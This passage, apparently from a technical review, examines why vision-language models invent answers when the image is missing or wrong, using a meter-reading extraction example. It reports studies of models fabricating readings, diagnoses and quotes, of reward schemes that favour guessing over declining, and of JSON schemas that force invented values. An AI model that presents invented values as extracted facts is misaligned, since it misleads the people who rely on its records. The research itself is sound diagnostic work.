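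Ahmed and colleagues used the same procedure to choose wrong images for all ten domains, which could have influenced the results. As a check, they built another set of blank and wrong images from the MMStar benchmark, using a different method. Qwen2.5-VL-7B's rate on this set was 38.0%, somewhat lower but of the same order.

### Why judges disagree

Most of these rates depend on a second model to classify which responses are mirages. Ahmed and colleagues got quite different rates from two such judges on the same responses. The rates in the table above, from 45.0% to 88.2%, come from a judge that had information about what the image showed. A judge that had only the response, with the template from Asadi and colleagues, gave the same models rates between 70.0% and 97.9%.

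Suppose the supplier sends the photo of the dog and asks for the meter reading, and the model replies, "The image shows a brown dog standing on a lawn." The reply is useful, and a person would see at once what had gone wrong. But the judge receives only text, so it can't check whether the photo shows a dog. It counts the reply as a mirage because the reply doesn't mention a missing image or express doubt.

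The image-aware judge avoids this error. It receives the question, the kind of image, a caption of the image the model received, and the response. The judge does not label a response a mirage if it acknowledges the problem with the image, or if the image is unrelated and the response describes what it shows. A response that claims the absent subject is present is always a mirage. The description of the dog is therefore acceptable. A reply that gave the receipt's 18452 loyalty points as a meter reading would be a mirage, even though the digits are on the paper, because it claims there is a meter when there isn't one.

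Another model, Qwen3-VL-32B, wrote the captions, which could have introduced errors. To check, Ahmed and colleagues gave the judge the images themselves for 12,000 of the responses, and its verdict stayed the same for 97.9% of them.

Human checks, however, showed that both judges count too many mirages. Two people labelled 420 responses without knowing which model had produced them or what the judges had decided, and a third person resolved their disagreements. Both judges caught about 96% of the responses that the people considered mirages. But the people agreed with only 60% of the image-aware judge's mirage labels and 48% of the text-only judge's.

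A rough calculation gives an idea of how much this could matter. If 60.4% of the flagged responses are real mirages, and the judge catches 95.7% of all the real ones, then a measured rate of 45.0% corresponds to a true rate of

0.450 × 0.604 / 0.957 ≈ 0.28

or 28%. This is probably too low for the released models. The 420 responses also came from models that Ahmed and colleagues had trained to decline, and where real mirages are rarer, a larger share of a judge's accusations will be false. The true rate for Qwen2.5-VL-7B may well lie somewhere between 28% and 45%. The comparison between models is on firmer ground, because the human labels put the five audited versions in the same order as the judge did.

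Some of these cases are hard for people to judge too. The two annotators disagreed on 46 of 140 responses to wrong images from the same domain, but on only 13 of 140 responses to blank images. A question about one chest X-ray may be partly answerable from another, which makes it unclear whether the model should have declined. The supplier would have the same trouble labelling its own tests if they included, for example, a photo of a meter's packaging with the serial number on it.

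The main weakness of the text-only judge doesn't affect Phantom-0, because no image was present and any description was therefore invented. But the method can undercount mirages there, because it accepts any response that expresses uncertainty, even one that goes on to invent an answer. "It is hard to be sure, but the reading is probably 12847" would not count as a mirage. That hedge is useful in a conversation, but an extraction system would record only the number.

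### From single answers to records

One experiment by Asadi and colleagues resembles an extraction request with a single field. They told Gemini 3 Pro that an image was attached when none was, and asked it to describe the image and put its final diagnosis between tags. Software then extracted the diagnosis. They did this 200 times for each of five kinds of medical image, including skin moles, heart traces and brain scans.

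"Normal" was among the most frequent results, as were responses without a diagnosis, including those where the model noticed that there was no image. But diseases together outnumbered them, with melanoma and a severe type of heart attack among the common ones. The invented values were consistently biased in one direction, so adding more records would not average out the errors. An electricity supplier would face a milder version of this problem if false readings tended towards typical household values, which its checks are least likely to flag.

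Requiring a record also prevents a model from simply describing an irrelevant picture, which the image-aware judge treats as harmless. Qwen2.5-VL-7B avoided a mirage 76% of the time when it received a picture from another domain, and some of those responses may have been such descriptions. The supplier's schema has no field in which a model could mention a dog, so every valid record for the dog picture is a false acceptance. The 23.7% mirage rate for pictures from another domain is therefore likely to be too low for a system like the supplier's, even if the judge overcounted mirages.

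False acceptances in extraction are much easier to count than mirages in conversation. If the supplier sends 200 photos known to show no meter, and its schema permits empty fields, ordinary software can count the records with any field filled in. No second model has to interpret the responses, so the disagreement between the judges doesn't arise.

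## Why training does not teach models to decline

Standard training teaches a vision-language model to reproduce answers to a huge number of questions about suitable images. A model can do this well without learning what to do with an unsuitable one. Ahmed and colleagues formalize this in two propositions. The first states how much ignoring the image increases training loss. The second states that the loss is never computed on inputs without valid evidence. In the meter example, the first proposition explains a guessed unit far better than an invented reading. Explaining the reading requires the second proposition and a general habit of answering, which instructions and rewards can strengthen.

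### The price of ignoring the image

With a base-2 logarithm, the training penalty is measured in bits. The penalty is 1 bit when the model gives the correct answer a probability of one half, and 2 bits when it gives it one quarter. V denotes the image, Q the question and A the listed answer. Ahmed and colleagues compare two ideal models by their average penalty over the training data.

A model that uses the image has the lowest average penalty only when its probabilities match the true chance of each answer given the question and image (Gibbs' inequality). This minimum is the entropy H(A | Q, V), which measures how uncertain the answer is when the question and image are known.

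A model that ignores the image has to give the same probabilities whatever the picture shows. It does best by matching how often each answer goes with the question, and its average penalty is H(A | Q). The price of ignoring the image is the difference between the two penalties:

H(A | Q) − H(A | Q, V) = I(A; V | Q)

The right-hand side is the conditional mutual information, which is the information the image adds about the answer once the question is known. If it is small, a model that does not use the image does almost as well in training as one that does.

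Ahmed and colleagues say this shows only that the loss can't rule out such a model, not that training produces one. They expect a bias towards text because the language model is already heavily trained when the visual part is still learning.

For the meter, suppose that every training photo is sharp, so the image settles every field and H(A | Q, V) is zero. The image then adds whatever uncertainty the question leaves. If 95% of the meters use kWh and 5% use MWh, the unit field is worth

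−0.95 log₂ 0.95 − 0.05 log₂ 0.05 ≈ 0.29 bits

Five uniformly random digits carry 5 × log₂ 10 ≈ 16.6 bits of information, and the eight digits of a serial number carry 26.6. A model could read both numbers from the photo but give "kWh" a fixed probability of 95% whatever the picture showed. This would add an average of 0.29 bits per record to its loss, less than 1% of the roughly 43.5 bits at stake. Training therefore barely discourages guessing "kWh", so we should expect models to do it. Ignoring the digits as well would add the other 43.2 bits to the loss on every record, so training would strongly discourage that.

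Real readings are more predictable than this. If the supplier's training prompts included last month's reading, and customers usually used between 100 and 400 kWh a month, only about 300 values would be plausible. The image would then add about 8 bits of information instead of 16.6. Context like this in the prompt reduces the training penalty for ignoring the photo.

Existing datasets vary just as widely in how much the images improve accuracy. Ahmed and colleagues asked five models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, 4,751 questions with and without the images. On MedXpertQA, a set of medical multiple-choice questions, average accuracy was 41% without the images and 43% with them. On DocVQA, which asks about scanned documents, it was 12% without the images and 89% with them. The supplier's task is much more like DocVQA.

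The models said they needed the image in 43% of responses on DocVQA, compared with 3% on MedXpertQA. On DocVQA, they still gave a substantive answer 39% of the time without the document, and the remaining responses were empty. So models invent answers quite often even where a guess rarely succeeds, and the penalty for ignoring the image can't explain that. Across the ten domains, models answered without the image less often where it mattered more, but this pattern mostly reflects question format. It nearly disappears when multiple-choice and open-ended questions are analyzed separately.

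### Language priors in the training data

Many training examples can be answered with little help from the image. Dong, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *VisNec*, score each example by the model's loss on the listed answer with the image masked, minus its loss with the image visible. This score is a practical, per-example counterpart of I(A; V | Q). A request to describe picture regions specified by coordinates scored 3.47. Questions such as whether a cow's horn is large or small scored 0.21, because general knowledge is nearly enough to answer them. *Does the Question Really Matter?* (2026) likewise reports that many visual training samples can be solved through linguistic shortcuts.

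Dong and colleagues then trained a model on only 15% of LLaVA-665K, a widely used training set, choosing high-scoring examples from each type of task. It matched the model trained on the full set across ten benchmarks. A random 15% reached 94.2% of full performance, so much of this result comes from redundancy in the dataset. The selection did not improve the score on POPE, a test of whether models report objects that aren't in the picture (86.0 against 86.4 with the full set). Choosing examples that need their images may make training more efficient, but these results give no sign that it teaches a model to decline.

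*Learning to See Before Seeing* (2025) describes a method that begins visual training with the images withheld, so the model learns to answer questions about pictures it doesn't have rather than decline them. Training then continues with the images, and benchmark performance improves. The paper attributes more of the gain to the model's prior knowledge, which lets it take shortcuts, than to other factors. Developers who judge a training method by benchmark scores alone could therefore inadvertently encourage mirages.

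But a model can use images well and still produce mirages. In a preliminary study, Ahmed and colleagues trained the projector of Qwen2.5-VL-7B with a loss that falls only if the answer depends on the image. On a sample of 64 training questions, the correct answer was about 140 times as probable with the right image as with a blank one before this training, and about 170,000 times as probable after it (both figures are geometric means). Yet the mirage rate, according to the text-only judge, fell by only about 4 percentage points. The study covered only one small model and kept its language model frozen. Still, the model relied heavily on its images when it had them and went on answering when it didn't, which is the supplier's problem.

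### Inputs the loss never touches

The loss is the average penalty over the training examples only. In the idealised version of training that Ahmed and colleagues analyse, each example pairs a question with a relevant image. Two models that agree on all those examples have the same loss even if one declines the photo of the dog and the other returns a reading, so the loss doesn't determine how a model responds to that photo.

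To say what it produces, they need an assumption. They suppose that the model fills the gap by averaging over the images that its training data make likely for the question:

p(a | q, no image) = ∫ p(a | q, v) p̂(v | q) dv ≈ p(a | q, v*)

Here p̂(v | q) is the model's implicit estimate of which images go with question q, and v* is the most likely image. A model asked about "this electricity meter" would answer as if a typical photo of a meter were attached. The proposition assumes, rather than shows, that models do this, and works out what would follow.

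The approximation on the right also holds only if one kind of image dominates. That is reasonable for the unit, since the most likely meter photo shows "kWh". It fails for the reading, because thousands of different displays are about equally likely. Averaging over them leaves each digit nearly random, and the model picks one value for each position, producing an arbitrary but believable number like the 12847 in the record for the dog.

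A model that guessed from the wording of the prompt could produce the same number. If a model accurately estimates which images go with the question, averaging over those images gives the same probabilities as guessing from the question alone. So you can't tell from a single invented field whether the model filled in an image.

Asadi and colleagues suggest that a model works in a different mode when it proceeds as if a missing image were there, and their experiment with GPT-5.1 offers some indirect evidence for this. They gave the model benchmark questions without the images, then repeated them with an instruction that acknowledged the missing image and asked for the best guess. With the instruction, accuracy fell on all three benchmarks. On MMMU-Pro, it fell in 23 subject categories and rose in 5. If the model had been guessing from the text in the same way both times, the scores should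 have been similar. However, an instruction to guess might also just make a model more cautious or less thorough, and they describe their account of the mechanism as inferential.

Imputation would also explain why the invented diagnoses in the medical test leaned towards disease. People tend to collect and publish images that show something noteworthy, so the most likely image for a medical question may well be abnormal.

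Actual training data are messier than the proposition assumes. Dong and colleagues found an example in LLaVA-665K where the question is which part of the picture the happy woman is in and the listed answer is "Left", but there is no woman in the picture. Such an example directly trains a model to answer a question its image doesn't support. OpenAI did the opposite when it trained GPT-5 on requests with missing content, so the coverage gap varies by developer.

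A model can avoid mirages even when its training has a gap in coverage. Qwen2.5-VL-7B, as released, avoided them on more than half of the invalid images, so something it learned in training carries over to such images. Fine-tuning suggests that how much carries over depends on what the model learned most recently.

### Fine-tuning on clean documents

Companies that want better extraction often fine-tune a model on their own documents, and they naturally choose legible ones with correct records. In a very similar setup, Ahmed and colleagues trained a small add-on to Qwen2.5-VL-7B for 800 steps on 3,000 questions with valid images and correct answers, then tested it on 500 other questions.

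| Result | As released | After fine-tuning on valid images only |
|---|---|---|
| Mirages, black image | 72.4% | 100% |
| Mirages, wrong image from the same domain | 37.2% | 93.6% |
| Mirages, image from another domain | 24.6% | 95.6% |
| Mirages, all invalid images | 44.7% | 96.4% |
| Correct on valid images | 49.0% | 56.2% |
| Valid images wrongly declined | 8 of 500 | 0 of 500 |

Both measures on valid images improved. If the supplier fine-tuned and tested the model only on clean meter photos, it would see higher accuracy and fewer needless requests for a second picture. It would then have good reason to deploy the new model, even though the model might now return a record for almost any photo of a dog.

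Part of the increase probably comes from the brevity of the listed answers, which had a median length of three tokens. A model that learns to reply so briefly stops writing sentences such as "The image shows a brown dog". The image-aware judge counts such descriptions as harmless, so losing them raises the mirage rate. But the model also stopped expressing doubt. The text-only judge, which gives credit only for expressed doubt, found it in about a quarter of the original responses to invalid images and in none of the 1,500 responses after fine-tuning.

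The experiment used one small model and one training run, and a stronger model might keep more of its tendency to decline. The answers were short, but a three-field record is just as short, so their length doesn't make the result less relevant to the supplier.

A model trained to decline one kind of unusable image may still answer when shown another. In a variant of the experiment, Ahmed and colleagues added black images to the training set, with a statement that the image was blank as the listed answer. The mirage rate fell to zero on black images but stayed at 91.6% on both kinds of wrong image. Adding a few black frames to the supplier's training set would therefore be unlikely to stop its model from answering when shown a receipt. Before any fine-tuning, the supplier should set aside unusable photos for testing both the old and new models.

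### Two kinds of mirage

The penalty for ignoring the image and the gap in coverage both concern the training objective. *Mirage Probes* (Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2026) looks inside trained models instead and suggests that mirages come from two mechanisms. With textual bias, the model answers from the wording of the question and uses no visual information. With a spurious image, it builds a false internal representation of a picture and answers from that. For the photo of the dog, the answer "kWh" could easily come from textual bias, while an invented reading might come from a spurious image of a meter display. Cleaning the text of the training data could reduce textual bias but would probably not remove spurious images.

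Ben-Levi and colleagues began by running each question with and without its image. They labeled the response with the image mirage-like if the two answers agreed and were worded very similarly, and non-mirage-like if the model declined to answer when the image was missing. They also had GPT-4o-mini rephrase each question four times and looked for rewordings that flipped the label. This gave them pairs of responses to the same image and nearly the same question, with opposite labels.

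They then trained probes, small classifiers that predict the label from a model's internal activations. As a check, they also trained a simple word-counting classifier on the response text. The table shows the accuracy of linear probes trained on the matched pairs, using the main internal state passed between layers. Random guessing would score 50%.

| Benchmark | Ovis2.5-2B: probe | Ovis2.5-2B: words only | Qwen3-VL-32B: probe | Qwen3-VL-32B: words only |
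|---|---|---|---|---|
| VQA-RAD (radiology) | 75.0% | 61.9% | 72.0% | 59.1% |
| MMMU-Pro (college subjects) | 65.0% | 57.7% | 57.8% | 54.8% |
| MedXpertQA (medicine) | 68.0% | 66.7% | 57.2% | 45.5% |

The probes beat the word counts every time, but twice by no more than 3 points. The signal is clearest on VQA-RAD, where a different probe, which uses the change in activations when the image is added, reached 97.4%. That figure is less impressive than it looks, because the label depends on whether the two responses match, and the activations come from a pass over those responses. Matching responses would therefore tend to produce a small change whatever the mechanism. The image encoder and the projector carried no detectable signal, which suggests that the behaviour arises in the language model.

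The argument for two mechanisms rests on differences between the benchmarks. Ben-Levi and colleagues measure how much the text of a question helps with their Prior Harnessing Index:

PHI = log p(correct answer | question) − log p(correct answer | "What is the answer?")

For Ovis, the average was 1.20 on MMMU-Pro and 0.30 on MedXpertQA, so the questions made the correct answers more probable. On VQA-RAD it was −0.41. GPT-5-mini also classified 98% of the questions behind VQA-RAD's mirages as needing the image, compared with 58% for MMMU-Pro and 50% for MedXpertQA. The researchers reason that if the text doesn't help and the model answers anyway, it must be relying on an invented picture. Mirages on the other two benchmarks would come from a mix of text cues and invented pictures, making them harder for a probe to separate.

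This explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is weak. VQA-RAD includes yes-or-no questions, and two answers of "yes" can agree by chance. Probes trained separately on questions that seemed to need the image and questions that didn't stayed around 60% accurate, although separating the mechanisms should have helped. The paper calls the account a hypothesis and the evidence correlational. It never tested a wrong image, so its results don't cover the receipt.

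Ahmed and colleagues regard the two accounts as complementary, which seems right. Whether the model guesses from the prompt or from an imagined display, ordinary training does not penalize it for giving a reading when the photo shows a dog. The distinction matters more to someone choosing a remedy than to the supplier, who gets a false reading either way.

### Instructions and rewards that favour answering

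Even if training leaves a model free to decline, its instructions can push it to answer. The direct-answer prompt that raised Qwen2.5-VL-7B's mirage rate from 44.7% to 89.9% included the instruction "Directly answer the question based on the image" and ruled out explanations. For pictures from another domain, the rate rose from 24.6% to 84.8%. The weights were the same in both conditions, so the model had not lost its ability to detect a mismatch. But some of the rise must come from ruling out harmless descriptions, as with fine-tuning on short answers.

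Instructions can also lower the rate, but not dependably. When Ahmed and colleagues told the same model, Qwen, to base its statements on the visual evidence, its mirage rate fell to 31.2%. Asadi and colleagues had seen higher rates when they gave leading models such an instruction. One difference is that Asadi and colleagues sent no image, whereas Qwen always had a picture to compare with the question, even if only a black one.

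Suresh, Dayal and colleagues (2026), in *When Visual Evidence Is Insufficient*, tested how much instructions can change models' default tendency to answer. They gave three small open models 900 questions that the accompanying images couldn't answer. Without special instructions, the models refused 13.9% to 34.7% of the questions. Telling them to refuse when the image lacked enough evidence raised the refusal rate by 19 to 45 percentage points, depending on the model and on whether the instruction came before or after the question. A control instruction about harmful requests changed the rate by −2 to +13 points, so the effect came mainly from the instruction's meaning rather than from the added text.

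So these models can refuse far more often than they do by default. But all 900 questions were unanswerable, so the higher rates don't show how well the models distinguish questions they should refuse from those they should answer. *From Knowing to Abstaining* (2026) treats the gap between what a model represents internally and what it does as a separate training problem.

The default itself may partly come from reinforcement learning, in which a model produces answers and training strengthens those that earn a high score. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, while a wrong answer and a decline both earn 0. If p is the chance of being right, answering earns p points on average, and declining earns nothing. Even a 1 in 100,000 chance of guessing a five-digit reading then favours a guess. If a wrong answer costs c points instead, answering pays only when

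p − c(1 − p) > 0, that is, when p > c / (1 + c)

With a penalty of 1 point, the model should answer only if it is more than 50% likely to be right.

*The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning* (Shi, Zhao and Song, 2025) reports a similar effect in mathematics. Standard reinforcement finetuning could cut a language model's refusal rate on unanswerable problems by more than 80%. Making unanswerable problems 10% of the training data largely restored appropriate refusals, with little loss of accuracy on solvable problems. As with the black images in Ahmed and colleagues' experiment, the model learned to decline once its training included cases where declining was correct.

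These were text problems, so the results don't show how much reinforcement learning contributes to mirages. Ben-Levi and colleagues also suspect reinforcement learning, proposing that both of their mechanisms are shortcuts to reward, but they didn't test this. It can't be necessary for mirages, because Ahmed and colleagues produced a mirage rate of 96.4% with ordinary supervised fine-tuning. The best direct evidence on recent commercial models is still about instructions. GPT-5.2 answered questions about missing images far more often when the prompt set a strict format.

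## How a required output format produces invented values

A schema is about the strictest output requirement a model can face. The supplier's schema has three fields, for eight digits, a number and one of two units, and none for reporting that the photo shows a dog. Even a model that recognises the dog has to fill the three fields or break the format. The usual remedy is to add an escape value, such as null or "insufficient evidence", that lets the model decline within the schema. This works very well for some models and hardly at all for others.

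### Removing tokens and rescaling the rest

Constrained decoding begins by turning the schema into a grammar, a set of rules that determines which text can come next in a valid record. After the opening of the unit field, for example, only "kWh" and "MWh" are legal. Before each token, software compares the model's whole vocabulary with the grammar and gives every illegal token a probability of zero, as *Decode-Time Grammars* (2026) describes. It then divides the remaining probabilities by their sum, so that they add up to 1 again. In the notation of *Schema-Key Wording as an Instruction Channel in Structured Generation under Constrained Decoding* (2026), slightly simplified:

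q(v) = p(v) / Z if token v is permitted, and q(v) = 0 if it is not

p(v) is the model's own probability for token v, q(v) is the probability after the correction, and Z is the sum of p over all permitted tokens.

To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose the supplier wants only the reading and the photo shows the dog. The table gives made-up probabilities for the first token of the answer.

| First token | Model's own probability | Only digits permitted | Digits or null permitted |
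|---|---|---|---|
| Start of a sentence that declines, such as "This photo shows a dog" | 0.90 | 0 | 0 |
| Any digit | 0.06 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| null | 0.04 | 0 | 0.4 |

If only digits are legal, Z is 0.06, and dividing the digits' total probability of 0.06 by Z gives 1. The model therefore starts a reading every time, even though it had put 94% of its probability on other tokens. If null is also legal, Z is 0.10, so digits get 0.6 and null gets 0.4. A system that samples tokens in these proportions would still start a reading for about six out of ten dog photos. A system that always takes the most probable token might do better or worse, depending on how the 0.06 is spread over the ten digits. It outputs null if every digit is below 0.04, but it outputs "1" if that digit alone has 0.05.

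Rescaling preserves the ratios between the permitted tokens' probabilities, so an escape value helps only to the extent that the model already gives it some probability. If the probability of null before rescaling were 0.0004 instead of 0.04, the model would choose null for fewer than 1% of dog photos.

With a good meter photo, the model puts nearly all its probability on digits, so Z is close to 1 and the correction changes almost nothing. The distortion is large only when the format forbids the model's most probable text, as we would expect for the dog photo. The finished record doesn't contain Z, so it looks the same in both cases.

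Requiring a full record has a second effect. The grammar dictates the opening brace, field names and punctuation, so the text before the reading already looks like an ordinary record. A sentence about a dog is an unlikely continuation, whatever the picture shows. The model may therefore assign a low probability to declining even before the software makes it impossible.

OpenAI warns that a model may hallucinate when the input is "completely unrelated to the schema", as it is in the dog case. The company suggests a prompt that tells the model to return empty parameters or a specific sentence when the input doesn't fit the task. The supplier's current schema allows neither, because no field can be empty or hold a sentence. The separate "refusal" field lets a response depart from the schema, but it is meant for safety refusals.

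### The same question in three formats

Usman (2026), in *PhantomFill*, measured how much difference the format makes by changing nothing else. The main inputs were 40 social media posts that showed counts, such as 12,400 likes and 870 replies, but none of the replies themselves. Thirteen models had to describe how people were reacting. They answered in one of three formats:

- a few sentences of prose
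- JSON in which every field permitted an escape value ("insufficient_evidence" or null)
- JSON with required fields and no escape value, including a sentiment chosen from a fixed list, a minimum number of themes and a representative quote

Nobody can tell from the counts what the replies contained, so any concrete description of them is fabricated. Ordinary code can therefore score the JSON by checking whether the fields contain anything other than escape values. Scoring the prose required a judge model, which agreed with a second judge on 93% of responses.

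Usman proposes two metrics. The Coerced Fabrication Rate is the share of responses that assert concrete values when the fields are required and no escape value exists. The Escape Utilization Rate is 100% minus the fabrication rate when an escape value is available. The table shows fabrication rates for all three formats, so its last column is the Coerced Fabrication Rate.

| Model | Prose | JSON with escape value | JSON with required fields |
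|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 2% | 0% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0% | 9% | 13% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98% | 90% | 90% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 55% | 58% | 0% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 88% | 60% | 100% |
| Gemma 4 e4B | 65% | 92% | 100% |
| Phi-4 14B | 92% | 98% | 100% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 95% | 100% | 100% |
| Mistral 7B | 82% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 100% | 100% | 100% |
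| Qwen3.5 2B | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3.5 0.8B | 98% | 100% | 100% |

GPT-5.5 shows the effect most clearly. It invented a reaction in 1 of 40 prose trials, in none of the trials with an escape value, and in every trial where the fields were required. Since it almost always recognised in prose that the replies were missing, the format must account for nearly all of the change.

The results for the nine open models (the last nine in the table) are much weaker evidence that the format causes invented values. Most of these models invented a reaction nearly every time in prose, so a required field could hardly raise the rate. Their main problem is that they don't decline in any format. Adding an escape value helped only Gemma 4 26B, which used it in 40% of trials and invented a reaction less often than it did in prose. Usman slightly overstates the result in the abstract by saying that all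 nine models ignored the escape value.

In these trials the schema was only part of the prompt, so a model could still break the format. Usman therefore reran the posts on five open models with constrained decoding. The models fabricated values in 98% to 100% of trials without an escape value and in 100% with one. In about 200 trials that allowed an escape value, the models never used it for the sentiment, the themes or the quote, but used it 12 times for a fourth field, the level of controversy. In a typical case, the model called the sentiment positive, listed three themes, invented a quote and then reported insufficient evidence about controversy.

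Usman concludes that the models avoid the escape value wherever using it would mean giving up an answer. This may be reading too much into 12 cases, nine from Qwen2.5 7B and three from Llama 3.1 8B. Perhaps these models give the escape value very little weight, except in a field for which the post offers few hints. Either way, the run confirms that a model may not use a token even when it is allowed to.

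Whether a model invents a value also depends on the type of field. In a second set of inputs, 20 customer support tickets included a statement that nobody had transcribed the call, and the schema required the customer's sentiment, the main complaints and a quote. GPT-5.5 invented a sentiment for all 20 tickets, because that field was an enum, which accepts only values from a fixed list. The quote field was a free string, so the model could write "no quote available" and invented no quotes. The complaints field was a list with a minimum length, and the model invented complaints for 3 of the 20 tickets.

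All three fields in the supplier's schema can lead to invented values because none of them accepts "not visible". The unit is an enum with two values, the reading is a number, and the serial number is a string that must be eight digits.

### Models that break the format

Claude Haiku 4.5 had a 0% fabrication rate with required fields because it never filled them in. In all 40 trials, it explained in prose why it couldn't complete the form honestly. Claude Opus 4.8 did the same in 39 of 53 trials. That is better than an invented reaction, but software that expects JSON would treat the response as a crash. Usman calls this the "refusal tax" and counts format violations separately. Only GPT-5.5 with an escape value produced no fabrications and no format violations.

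Opus sometimes responded in a better way. On the support tickets, it returned valid JSON of its own design, with a status of "insufficient_data" and a reason. This broke the required schema, but ordinary software could have parsed it. When Usman included the transcript, the four commercial models filled in every field correctly for all 20 tickets, so they had been cautious earlier because the transcript was missing.

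The supplier would probably lose this protection because it uses constrained decoding, which blocks a prose explanation from the first token and would also block Opus's improvised record. Usman didn't test the Claude models with constrained decoding. If they behaved like GPT-5.5 under it, Haiku's fabrication rate would rise from 0% towards 100%.

A warning in the prompt may not help either. Usman added an instruction that forbade inferring sentiment. It had cut fabrication in prose from 39% to 4% in an earlier version of the task, but with required fields it made no difference to GPT-5.5 or three of the five other models. Phi-4's fabrication rate fell from 100% to 0% because it returned null everywhere, but the schema didn't permit null, so constrained decoding would have blocked those answers. With only ten trials per model, the test could have missed smaller effects.

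### What applies to photos

There seems to be no published version of this experiment with images, so applying it to the receipt and the dog is an inference. The arithmetic of constrained decoding is the same for images because it applies to the output tokens, but the fabrication rates don't carry over. A support ticket states in words that the transcript is missing, whereas a VLM has to recognize that a photo contains no meter. On the other hand, a dog is a much more obvious mismatch than a post without its replies, so a model might be more likely to use the escape value.

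The posts are closer to a meter photo with the serial number outside the frame, where the input is of the right kind but one of the requested facts is absent. *UNIKIE-BENCH* (2026), which tests extraction from images of documents, describes similar errors. One model returned an address that appeared nowhere in the picture. According to the benchmark's error analysis, such inventions are a particular problem when target fields are missing. Another model put the net total in the field for the gross amount, much as the loyalty points on the receipt ended up in the meter reading.

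Some evidence also suggests that VLMs leave escape options unused. *Investigating Length Bias and Robustness in LVLMs for Multiple-Choice Question Answering* (2026) removed the correct answer from questions about images, which left "None of the above" as the only right choice. In the version without class names, Qwen2.5-VL-7B chose it for 3.2% of questions about birds and 3.8% of questions about dogs, while InternVL2.5-8B chose it for 17.7% and 33.5%. These are small, old models, and the wrong options were presumably plausible. The models did reliably choose "None of the above" in trivial cases, and a photo of a dog in place of a meter may be such a case.

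The nearest evidence with images for commercial models is still OpenAI's test of GPT-5.2 on missing images. A strict format also made that model answer more often, but the increase was smaller than GPT-5.5's in PhantomFill, mainly because GPT-5.2 already answered so often when the format was loose.

### Schemas when the answer is there

When the input contains the answer, enforcing the schema has mixed and mostly small effects, so these inputs give the supplier little reason to go back to only asking for JSON in the prompt.

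In *ExtractBench*, Ferguson, Pennington and colleagues (2026) gave six commercial models 35 PDF documents, first with the schema in the prompt and then with each provider's structured output mode. The share of valid records fell from 51% to 37%, although structured output is meant to raise it. Most of this drop occurred because the providers support only part of the JSON Schema standard, and all of them rejected the schema for résumés. Without the résumés, the number of valid records fell only from 81 to 77 out of 168. The supplier's three fields are unlikely to run into such limits.

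Accuracy in ExtractBench rose in some cases and fell in others, sometimes by a large amount. *Lot Machine Multimodal Lot Extraction from Auction Catalogs* (Zinnen, Mund and colleagues, 2026) reports smaller changes for records extracted from 152 page images. Singh and colleagues made the same comparison on meeting transcripts with three models. *SO-Bench* (Feng, Ma and colleagues, 2026) compares prompts with structured output modes on about 1,200 pairs of images and schemas. The table gives examples from all four. The measures differ, so only the two figures within a row are comparable.

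| Test and model | Measure | Schema in prompt | Schema enforced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ferguson and colleagues, GPT-5 on credit agreements | Fields passed | 86.9% | 70.0% |
| Ferguson and colleagues, GPT-5.2 on research papers | Fields passed | 6.2% | 51.0% |
| Zinnen and colleagues, Gemini Flash | Similarity to correct record | 0.72 | 0.75 |
| Zinnen and colleagues, InternVL3.5 | Similarity to correct record | 0.71 | 0.69 |
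| Singh and colleagues, Gemini 2.5 Flash | Exact values | 23.7% | 27.0% |
| Singh and colleagues, GPT-5.4 | Exact values | 18.0% | 17.3% |
| Feng and colleagues, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Fields matched | 76.2% | 71.8% |

All six models that Feng and colleagues compared did slightly worse with the schema enforced, by 1.7 to 5.1 points. Small models can lose much more. In *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026), merely asking for JSON changed accuracy by between −5.7 and +3.4 points, but enforcing it cost Llama-3.1-8B 25.3 points. (The cost for the two other models was 1.2 and 4.4 points.)

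Small models also benefit most from format enforcement. Without it, the ones that Zinnen and colleagues ran on their own hardware produced no valid JSON. In *Constrained Decoding Eliminates Structural Failures in Small LLMs* (Chavan, 2026), two models wrote the prices on a receipt as text instead of numbers, and enforcement raised their accuracy on that task from 0% to 100%. Chavan also gives an example of enforcement's limits, in which one model produced a correctly formatted request to send an email, but the body of the email read "1. 2. 3. 4. 5."

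A schema doesn't necessarily make a model accept more bad inputs. *When JSON Is Not Enough* (2026) measured how often models that take customers' orders accepted an order unsafely. Across four models, the rate was 0.3 to 5 percentage points lower with a JSON schema than with a prompt alone.

These results are compatible with PhantomFill's. When the answer is in the input, the grammar already allows most of the tokens the model ranks highest, so it changes little. Tests on answerable inputs therefore can't show what happens with an irrelevant image like the dog. Scoring choices can also hide invented values. Zinnen and colleagues, for example, left invented catalogue entries out of their main score because they reasoned that later processing could filter them out.

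Turning off enforcement would do little to fix the problem, since GPT-5.5 invented a reaction in every trial when the schema was only in the prompt. The supplier would do better to keep enforcement on and change the schema.

### Placeholders that look like data

SO-Bench uses placeholders for required fields that the model can't extract from the picture. Under its prompt, the model should first use any default in the schema. Otherwise, it should enter "#" for a string, 0 for a number, and the first listed value for an enum. If "#" would break a rule, the model should build the shortest valid string from characters such as "A" or "0". It may return null only where the schema explicitly allows it.

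Applied to the dog and the supplier's original schema, these rules give:

```json
{"serial_number": "00000000", "reading": 0, "unit": "kWh"}
```

This is safer than a reading of 12847, because a billing system can easily reject a serial number of eight zeros. But the other two values are ambiguous, since a newly installed meter may read 0 and "kWh" is the right unit for most meters. The same prompt tells the model never to hallucinate values, yet anyone who reads "kWh" in the database will assume it came from the photo. Feng and colleagues also used these rules to produce training data, so a model trained on that data would learn to fill such fields rather than leave them empty.

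Other projects use values that could not be real answers. Zinnen and colleagues ask for an empty string, *VAREX* (2026) asks for null, and *MInfoVisQA* (2026) has the model write "UNANSWERABLE" in the only output field. For a meter reading, null is the best of these, because it works in a numeric field and nobody can mistake it for a quantity.

### A meter schema that permits declining

The supplier could rewrite its schema like this:

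```json
{
  "type": "object",
  "properties": {
    "status": {
      "type": "string",
      "enum": ["complete", "partial", "unreadable",
               "not_electricity_meter", "no_image"]
    },
    "reason": {"type": ["string", "null"]},
    "serial_number": {"type": ["string", "null"], "pattern": "^[0-9]{8}$"},
    "reading": {"type": ["number", "null"], "minimum": 0},
    "unit": {"type": ["string", "null"], "enum": ["kWh", "MWh", null]}
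  },
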